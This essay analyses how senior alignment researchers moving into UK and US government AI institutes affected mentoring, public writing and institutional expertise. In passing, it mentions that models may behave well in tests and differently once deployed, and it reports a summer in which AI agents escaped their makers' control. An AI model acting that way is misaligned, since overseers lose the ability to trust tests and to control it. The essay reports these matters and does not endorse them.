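The number of applicants whom mentors wanted but couldn't take is a better sign of a mentor shortage than the number of rejections, because MATS might have rejected many of those applicants even with more mentors. Mentors ranked 189 applicants, and 63 of them ended up on the waiting list. The true number whom mentors wanted but couldn't take is probably higher, since a mentor with room for one fellow has little reason to rank ten, and MATS had already used automated scoring to cut the pool to a size that mentors could review.

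Applicants interested in theory were also overrepresented on the waiting list. About 31% of all applicants had chosen the Theory track, compared with 39 of the 63 people on the list (62%). Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 39 may have been waiting for a place on an experimental project. Still, supervision seems to have been especially scarce in theory, the kind of work Irving and Christiano are known for.

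There are some signs that the shortage has eased. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 57 mentors, chosen from 115 applicants, for 98 fellows. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so the number of fellows per mentor fell from 1.7 to 1.2.

But mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than employing one. MATS expects mentors to meet each fellow for at least an hour a week over 10 to 12 weeks, while an employer has to supervise a junior researcher for years. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said the bottleneck was people who could quickly become research leads and managers. He believed one manager at Anthropic had 18 people reporting to them. Meeting each for an hour a week would take nearly half of a 40-hour week.

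*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring, also finds that senior mentors are scarce. It estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the estimated number of full-time technical safety researchers in 2025. The review relies heavily on the MATS interviews, so the two are not independent.

Resolution is Irving's new nonprofit. Its founders write that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is delaying the use of available funding, and that their own recruitment may worsen the shortage. They don't plan to hire or develop people who still need substantial mentorship, and they accept that this may reduce opportunities for beginners. They also write that researchers learn through long experience and "intensive mentorship" which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and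 that AI models don't yet have this judgement to the same degree as the best people.

Nearly all of this evidence is from 2025 and 2026. Irving and Christiano changed jobs in 2024, when the field was smaller and the shortage may have been more or less severe.

### Who took over their juniors?

None of the three has published a list of the people he supervised. Irving's best-known recruit is Beth Barnes, who later built METR, but she stopped working under him years before he joined the government.

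Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah and their managers presumably took over his staff at DeepMind, but the company hasn't said who went to whom. His two DeepMind co-authors on debate theory kept working with him, so his change of employer affected them less.

Christiano left far fewer people behind at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Jacob Hilton took over its small theory team, and under him the center was able to train newcomers. It offered places to MATS fellows for June to August 2026, when Christiano was only just returning as executive director. According to MATS, each fellow at ARC would meet with a mentor for at least an hour a week, often two or three, and would probably spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers there or learning about their work.

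Krueger's students lost little of his mentorship, since he kept his post at Cambridge while he advised the Taskforce. He has continued to mentor since. Around the turn of 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he expected Krueger to mentor in the current MATS programme. The research would be about which messages and standards on AI risk could lead to action, so any fellows he took would learn something closer to advocacy than to alignment.

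### Supervision inside government

Irving had many people to advise at the fast-growing UK institute. He told 80,000 Hours that its strong junior staff "sometimes can benefit from more experienced advice". In *Reflections on AISI* he promises early-career recruits that "world-class research leaders" will mentor them. He was advertising the institute there, but the promise fits the rest of what he says about the job.

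He probably mentored each person less closely as his advising spread from safety cases to most of the institute's research teams. A researcher on the cyber team might have got an hour of excellent advice about statistics from him and then nothing more for a month. That is useful, but it is much less than the apprenticeship through which people learn to choose problems. Members of the Alignment Team probably got something closer to that, and two of them, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, later joined him in founding Resolution.

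The institute also trained people who didn't work for it. MATS names it among the groups that would supervise fellows in summer 2026. In a guide for applicants, MATS also lists it among the organisations whose staff have mentored more than 500 researchers since late 2021, but doesn't say how many of them the institute's staff mentored. The research sponsors who worked with the alignment fund's shortlisted applicants must also have taught some newcomers a good deal about the field.

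There is much less to say about Christiano. He very likely supervised some of the staff who tested models at the US institute. They may have learned a lot from him, but they were learning to run evaluations, and nobody seems to have recorded any of them going on to do alignment research.

Irving's government job involved more training of beginners than his next one, at Resolution, probably will. He told 80,000 Hours that the institute's Alignment Team had bet on building up the field, while Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines", meaning automated research. If he had founded a nonprofit in 2023 instead of joining the government, he might have hired more juniors than Resolution intends to, because AI models were far less able to do research then.

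### The loss in person-years

Suppose, as an invented example, that a senior researcher who normally supervises three people a year spends two years in government. She gives up six person-years of supervision, and her old colleagues take on half of it, leaving a loss of three. In government she supervises two juniors a year who spend half their time on alignment, which adds back two person-years. The field's net loss is one person-year of alignment supervision.

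In each of the other rows, one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption | Given up | Colleagues take over | Given in government | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 | 3 | 2 | Loss of 1 |
| Colleagues take over nobody | 6 | 0 | 2 | Loss of 4 |
| Colleagues take over everybody | 6 | 6 | 2 | Gain of 2 |
| None of the juniors' government work is on alignment | 6 | 3 | 0 | Loss of 3 |
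| All of it is on alignment | 6 | 3 | 4 | Gain of 1 |
| She used to supervise six people a year | 12 | 6 | 2 | Loss of 4 |
| She is away for six months | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Loss of 0.25 |
| A year with her is worth two with a colleague | 6 | 1.5 | 2 | Loss of 2.5 |

When a senior researcher joins a government institute, her colleagues' actions and the kind of work she supervises there can turn the field's loss into a gain. The length of her absence affects only the size of the loss or gain.

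Supervisors are scarce, so her colleagues may have no time to spare. If they take on three person-years of her supervision by dropping three of their own, the field still loses four person-years, as it would if they had taken on nobody. It loses less only if her colleagues had spare time or her employer hires another supervisor from outside the field.

Irving's case is probably close to the fifth row at first and to the starting assumptions later, when he spread his time over the whole institute. He may have supervised more than three people at DeepMind, but DeepMind was better placed than most employers to replace him. Christiano's case is closest to the fourth row, since the US institute did hardly any alignment research, though he may have had fewer than three people to supervise at ARC. The field lost close to nothing in Krueger's case.

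Even a loss of four person-years of supervision would be small compared with what the field now provides. The 120 fellows in MATS's summer programme get between 23 and 28 person-years in a single season.

However, averages obscure the most important part of mentorship. Barnes counts as one person in a calculation like this, but she went on to found an organisation that has employed and trained many others. If a senior researcher finds one such person every five years, two years away means a 40% chance of missing somebody who would have mattered more than everyone else in the table. Someone Irving advised in government could also turn out to matter that much, though it is too early to know. Barnes might well have done as much under another supervisor.

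### Christiano's public writing

Christiano's influence had never depended mainly on the people he supervised, because he also wrote for the whole field on the Alignment Forum and answered critics there. Longterm Wiki's *Paul Christiano's AI Alignment Research* preserves part of his forum profile as of 15 March 2026, including his four most popular posts and the top of a full list that appears to be sorted newest first.

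A simple measure of the change is the number of posts published under his name in the two years before his appointment on 16 April 2024 and in the 23 months from then to the date of the copy. The count leaves out comments, papers and posts that appeared only on other sites.

There were at least four posts before the appointment:

- June 2022: his agreements and disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much more pessimistic writer on AI risk
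- December 2022: why alignment differs from its near-term applications
- January 2023: the impact of research on reinforcement learning from human feedback
- October 2023: companies' policies for scaling up AI responsibly, and regulation

There were none afterwards. The true number before the appointment is probably higher, because the copy shows only his most popular older posts.

He took the job almost six months after the October 2023 post. He may have begun to write less before he joined the government, but the gap is weak evidence of that, because someone who publishes four posts in two years at random intervals would have no post in about 37% of six-month periods. A gap of 23 months would happen only about 2% of the time, so something had changed, and the new job is the obvious candidate.

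He was similarly silent on another site, the Effective Altruism Forum, where his profile listed 278 comments in both August 2025 and July 2026. The comment at the top of the list is undated, but it mentions something ARC did in November 2023, so he wrote it then or later. He may have stopped commenting there well before 2025. The comment count is weaker evidence than the posts, since many of the comments are about things like nuclear power and the taste of plant-based burgers.

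The field also lost public debates between Christiano and people who disagreed with him. On 11 December 2022, he debated Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture on Slack, and Conjecture published the transcript. Alfour was pessimistic because he thought companies were racing each other, alignment was hard in ways people deal with badly, and little time was left. Someone new to the field could read the exchange and see where two informed people disagreed. Christiano seems to have had no comparable public exchange while he was an official.

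His two papers from autumn 2024 probably both came from work done before his appointment, so anyone who judged his activity by his papers would have noticed his absence at least six months late.

### What could an official say?

Officials can't write as freely as other researchers. The British Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without permission, and American ethics rules restrict how federal employees use nonpublic information. The British and American institutes also tested unreleased models that companies had shared in confidence, so Christiano couldn't have used a company's secret results to illustrate a post about alignment.

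He could presumably still have written about mathematics. Irving published work on debate while at the UK institute, which suggests that a government job allows this. Britain and America have different rules, but neither government would have an obvious reason to object to a post about heuristic arguments.

Opinions on policy are more delicate. Christiano's estimates of the chance of doom had caused a row before he started work at the US institute, and another such post could have damaged his employer. Irving seems to have become more outspoken after he left. In his 2024 essay for the institute, he argued only for coordination in general. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that AI development should slow down immediately, and that no chief executive wanted to hear the argument for one company slowing down alone. AI had advanced a great deal by then, so he may simply have changed his mind.

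Resolution's founders had a similar problem in mind when they decided not to join an AI company. They write that they might find only obstacles to alignment, and that in that case "it is easier to be loud from the outside".

Official rules can't explain all of Christiano's silence. He announced his return to ARC in a detailed post while still advising the US institute one day a week, so part-time officials can evidently publish their views on alignment. He had probably stopped being technical lead some months before March 2026, when his profile still showed nothing new. A lack of time, or a preference for research over writing about it, would better explain his silence in those months.

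### Who was choosing the field's problems?

How much this matters depends on whether the field still relied on Christiano. Kidd divides researchers into "connectors", who turn theoretical arguments into new lines of research, "iterators", who develop them, and "amplifiers", who manage people and projects. He names Christiano as a connector, along with Buck Shlegeris, known for AI control. Kidd says organisations rarely hire connectors, because anyone good enough is already well known and usually leads their own organisation.

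If there are so few senior alignment researchers, one of them going silent could affect what many others work on. In his most popular post, Christiano complains that researchers are drawn to whatever problems are easiest to make progress on, and that relatively few work effectively on the problems that matter most. A field with that weakness needs respected people who keep pointing it out. By 2026, Resolution's founders thought most safety research at AI companies had "collapsed into too few total bets".

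It would be unfair to blame this on Christiano's absence. Companies have their own reasons to prefer research that helps with their current models. He had also made his complaint in 2022, when he was free to repeat it, and the companies evidently converged anyway.

There is good evidence that other people were already setting the field's direction. Kidd says that most of its money and staff now go into one broad strategy, which is to keep AI systems under control while using them to speed up alignment research. He credits the idea of a minimal AI alignment researcher to Jan Leike, who was already leading a large company team, OpenAI's Superalignment team, before Christiano became an official. Leike led that team until May 2024 and now helps to lead alignment research at Anthropic.

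Newcomers' choices are also evidence of who has influence. Of the 126 people MATS offered places in summer 2026, 107 had chosen the Empirical track. In the biggest group of mentors, according to MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch project ideas at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some before stating their preferences. Neel Nanda, who leads a separate group on interpretability, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. The median fellow is 27, and these mentors probably have more effect on what fellows work on than any post on the Alignment Forum.

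Their influence in 2026 doesn't prove they were influential in early 2024, and some may have gained it partly because older leaders had gone quiet. MATS told a reader of its interview report that organisations used to want few connectors because most had one founder whose agenda everyone else carried out. Most of the technical organisations it interviewed now expect connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. If they are right, a connector's absence would have hurt the field less in 2024 than it would today.

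The field had plenty of other leaders in experimental work but very few in alignment theory, and the companies did hardly any theory. A student who wanted to work on heuristic arguments in 2025 could read ARC's update or apply to Hilton's team, but the agenda's founder had made no recent public statement about which parts he still believed in. When he returned in 2026, he wrote that one of the two assumptions behind the agenda was more likely to be false than true, which the student would have wanted to know before choosing a thesis.

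## What remained in government when leaders changed?

By December 2026 the British institute was on its third director, and the American one was last reported to have no permanent director. Neither seems to have had a full-time senior alignment researcher among its leaders. The British institute had kept much of its ability to test models, but several members of its Alignment Team had left with Irving. The American centre still had Christiano as an adviser, but he had agreed in September to stay out of its model evaluations, the work it had hired him to do.

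### Three British directors in about a year

The changes in London began in August 2025, when Jade Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser while remaining the institute's Chief Technology Officer. Her new role gave the institute direct access to Downing Street but left her less time for its work. That autumn the founding director, Ollie Ilott, became interim director general for AI in the science department. Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced him as interim director. *Transformer* expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies and confirm its focus on national security.

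Beaumont was director for about a year at most. Henry de Zoete, a technology investor and former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had the job by 7 September 2026, when the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to him. The committee had asked in July to meet the institute, which took almost two months to confirm. The committee gave no reason for the delay, which may have been related to the change of director.

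Ilott had moved again by then. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that he would lead a new AI Taskforce in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. (Despite its name, this is not the taskforce of 2023 that became the institute.)

Leung gave up both her full-time jobs at the end of September, for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to Ilott's taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The AI minister thanked her for building the institute, for an AI deal with Ukraine and for the government's AI Growth Zones, which suggests her time had been divided among too many projects.

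So the British government didn't lose most of these people altogether. Ministers can still ask Ilott or Leung how the institute tests models, and Nate Burnikell, the Chief Strategy Officer, has worked there since it began, but none of the three is a senior alignment researcher.

### Who runs alignment research now?

Irving announced in 2026 that he would soon leave the institute because his family was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He promised in *Reflections on AISI* to stay on as an adviser and to help recruit experienced people.

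By November the AI Security Institute had two research directors, Chris Summerfield and Pawan Mudigonda. Mudigonda had been a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to invent and improve algorithms. The institute hasn't said whether he replaced Irving. His knowledge of AI systems that do research is useful to officials who worry about AI building its own successors. But the institute's description of him doesn't suggest that he has led an alignment team, and Summerfield is a cognitive neuroscientist. The institute therefore seems to have nobody in its announced research leadership who meets the test, as was the case in early 2024 between Krueger's departure and Irving's arrival.

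The institute's public list of leaders doesn't include a chief scientist, a head of alignment or a head of the Alignment Project. The institute still lists alignment among its research areas, so somebody presumably runs the team and reports to one of the two research directors. The omissions may also be partly an oversight, because the grant total on the same page is still "more than £15 million", which was the size of the Alignment Project before most of its later funding arrived.

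The Alignment Project made 60 grants, and someone has to read the results and decide which deserve more money. It matters who does this, because only an alignment specialist can tell whether, for example, an economist's theorem about incentives is relevant to real models. Irving could still help as an adviser, but some of the people who had run the fund with him no longer worked for the government.

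### The founding of Resolution

Irving left with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the Alignment Team to found a nonprofit. Their four co-founders came from Timaeus, a research group that studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. They launched it as Sequent around June 2026 and later renamed it Resolution. More Alignment Team researchers were joining, but the founders didn't say how many, so it is unclear what share of the team the institute lost.

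The founders think that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and that before anyone trains such a system, the companies' experiments are unlikely to show that it will be safe. A model may behave well in every test and then behave differently when it runs a large project for months. The founders want principled reasons to expect the good behaviour to carry over, though they don't expect outright proof. They plan to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once, any of which could fail, and to have AI models do much of the work.

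They also expect the approaches to fill each other's gaps. For example, the proof behind prover-estimator debate assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, and it is of little practical use if real training never does. People who study how networks learn may be able to find out whether it does, and if the two groups work in the same building, they can discuss it every week rather than twice a year.

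Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, some at its main office in Berkeley and others working remotely from places such as London and Melbourne. A few research directors will report to Irving but choose their own problems and hire their own teams. The founders want to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if automated research goes well. Even the first target exceeds the British institute's annual budget of about $88 million.

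They considered joining an AI company, which would have given them models, security and a close view of the training process. They stayed independent for two main reasons. If alignment turns out to be harder than the companies hope, they want to be free to say so loudly. They also feared that a company would gradually pull them into urgent work on its current models, whatever it had promised when it hired them.

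Clark welcomed this independence in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, because it would let Resolution raise the alarm if a leading company did something dangerous. His support is notable because he co-founded Anthropic, which Resolution could criticise, although he risks little by expressing that support in a newsletter.

These reasons explain why the founders didn't join a company, but not why the whole group couldn't have stayed in government. Irving was moving for his family and had come to think more highly of independent research. A British institute would also have struggled to build a large office in Berkeley or raise money on this scale.

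Those who left for Resolution gave up the institute's access to unreleased models for testing. Resolution will have to persuade companies that its security is good enough to trust it with their models. Its founders accept that some companies may be unable to share their best models even if they want to, because the decision won't always be the companies' alone.

### What the institute could still do

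The AI Security Institute went on publishing evaluations. In October 2026 it was featuring a study of how well models that anyone can download perform at hacking. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These evaluations had never depended much on Irving, so his departure was unlikely to stop them.

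Research on controlling untrusted models could also continue without him. Irving writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have now deployed monitors that check what their models have done. If the companies allow it, the institute's researchers can therefore study real defences as well as simulated ones.

A letter the institute published on 30 November 2026 is better evidence that some of the alignment expertise had become institutional. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's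 ability to oversee them.

The Alignment Team had written something close to this in its research agenda in May 2025. Eighteen months later, an investor and a strategy official told the Prime Minister much the same thing on behalf of the whole institute. Irving may have advised them, but they might also have reached this view without any alignment researchers, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their makers' control. Retaining researchers who could solve a problem is also much harder for an institution than continuing to believe that the problem is unsolved.

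Burnham took the warning seriously, quoting the letter to a committee of MPs and saying he wanted the G20 countries to sign an agreement on AI in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* adds that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and that Burnham is offering the institute's expertise to other countries. His first proposed principle is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This involves alignment as well as testing, so the government was asking for more alignment expertise just after losing some of its own.

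Expertise is also of limited use without access to models. In September 2026, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, after letting it test Mythos Preview five months earlier. The institute's staff can't have lost much skill in that time, but companies provide access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

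### The American staff under a new name

The renaming of the US institute in June 2025 changed what its technical staff worked on more than the skills they needed. Before the renaming, managers had already told staff to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" and encouraged them to work on "America First" projects, according to a Wired report cited in Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. Under the new name, staff were also to assess systems from rival countries.

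An engineer who can test an American model's hacking ability can run the same test on a Chinese one. Christiano was still technical lead after the centre changed its name, so it didn't immediately lose its best-known expert. The most visibly damaging departures came in 2026.

### Burns's few days and Fall's three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. His tenure ended within days, and there are two accounts of how it ended.

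According to the Washington Post, as summarised by MeriTalk, Burns was already director when officials asked him to resign, because the White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's version, in which Burns was still going through the joining process when the department chose Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

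The accounts disagree about whether Burns had started the job. The Post attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same reason and says he lasted four days, but it may be repeating the Post, which would leave only one source for this claim. The explanation is plausible because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department offered no other explanation.

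If the Post is right, the government had begun to treat experience at a leading AI company as a reason to reject someone, at least when the company was out of favour. In 2024 both institutes had wanted people with that experience, and Christiano and Irving had each led a team at such a company. Anthropic researchers considering government work would have had good reason to hesitate after April.

Fall was a different sort of leader, a neuroscientist by training who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that he took part in talks with Anthropic about restoring access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government had restricted in June. The centre therefore had some role in a major decision about AI. But it wasn't among the named participants in Gold Eagle, a programme the White House launched in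 July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

Fall resigned that month, and the administration didn't say why. A department spokesperson said in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that Arvind Raman, who also runs the rest of NIST as its director, would become acting director.

### The centre stops publishing

By the time Fall resigned, the centre had published assessments of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two Chinese models that the British institute also tested. It then stopped making its reports public. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), in August Congress began asking why, and the centre still wasn't publishing them on 8 November.

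The centre may well have kept testing models in private, and its partners could still publish, as Scale AI did in October with its chemistry questions. Companies can also fix flaws the centre reports to them confidentially. But outside researchers can't check the methods or notice when a test is too easy, and businesses choosing between models get no warning.

The White House was also taking more control. In October CNA, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to its science policy director and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, about when Burns lost the job, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both directors to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. That would fit the Post's account that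 the White House learned of Burns's background only after the department had chosen him.

Critics told the Associated Press that political oversight could lead the centre to alter or soften its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence, and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but if the centre doesn't publish its results, outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether anyone has changed them.

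### Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation

In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business and owns a significant stake in it. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the business's board. He remained an adviser to the US institute.

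Christiano's two roles create an obvious conflict of interest. The US institute tests models from OpenAI and its competitors, so he could have studied a rival's unreleased model while also advising OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation said in a one-sentence footnote to its announcement that, as a government adviser, he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models.

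This broad recusal removes the worst of the problem. But he can't forget what he learned before September about competitors' models and the government's testing methods. It is also unclear what counts as related to OpenAI. For example, voluntary guidance from the institute on how long companies should test a model before release might not count, because it would apply to every company, yet it could save or cost OpenAI a lot of money.

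A government tester who hopes to join a company's board has a reason not to annoy the company. Nothing suggests that this influenced Christiano, whose institute published unflattering results about the safeguards on Anthropic's model, but other officials may be easier to influence.

There may also be a smaller conflict of interest. OpenAI helped fund the Alignment Project, which gave a grant to Christiano's Alignment Research Center, so some of OpenAI's money may support the work of someone who oversees OpenAI. OpenAI says it had no influence over which projects were chosen, and the grant was for research Christiano would want to do anyway.

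The case for the appointment is that few board members know how safety tests go wrong. If OpenAI's staff report that a model failed to complete a dangerous task, other directors might accept the result, but Christiano can ask how many attempts they gave it, what tools it had, and whether anyone had trained it to try harder. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that Christiano's government experience and technical judgement would strengthen the board's oversight. Taylor was defending his own board's choice, but Christiano is not an especially comfortable choice for OpenAI. He has publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the foundation said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions.

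He may also have more power there than he had in government. The US institute couldn't stop a release, but the foundation controls the company, so a committee member who convinces his colleagues may be able to change what the company does.

The appointment was mostly a loss for the US institute. Christiano was already down to one day a week, and the recusal keeps him out of evaluations, which were the main reason for having him. He can still advise on standards and reducing risks, as long as OpenAI isn't involved.

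### The two institutes in late 2026

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | About $10 million |
| Director | Henry de Zoete, in post by September 2026 | No permanent director from July to at least November 2026 |
| Publication | Still publishing evaluations and research | No longer publishing its own evaluations by August 2026 |
| Senior alignment researchers | Irving, as an adviser | Christiano, as a part-time adviser who stays out of evaluations |
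| Other experienced leaders | Summerfield and Burnikell full-time or nearly so, Leung as vice-chair | Three senior officials due to move to the White House |

On 30 November, the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. It is closer to one-ninth at the exchange rate in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which valued £360 million at about $480 million. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference in expertise, because the American centre can borrow specialists from other agencies, as it did when the National Security Agency helped it test o1. But borrowed specialists go back to their own agencies, and the centre still needs permanent staff who know how to turn the specialists' knowledge into a test.

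Britain's larger budget probably did more than any single appointment to keep its expertise in government. With more than 100 technical staff, the institute could continue testing even as it changed its director twice and lost its chief scientist. It was weaker in alignment research, where a small team had formed around one man and some of its members left when he did.

Publication also helps preserve expertise. A new American director could rebuild many of the 2024 tests from the reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which describe the tasks, the tools and the testers' mistakes. To understand the work done since the summer of 2026, she would need the centre's private files and help from any remaining staff.
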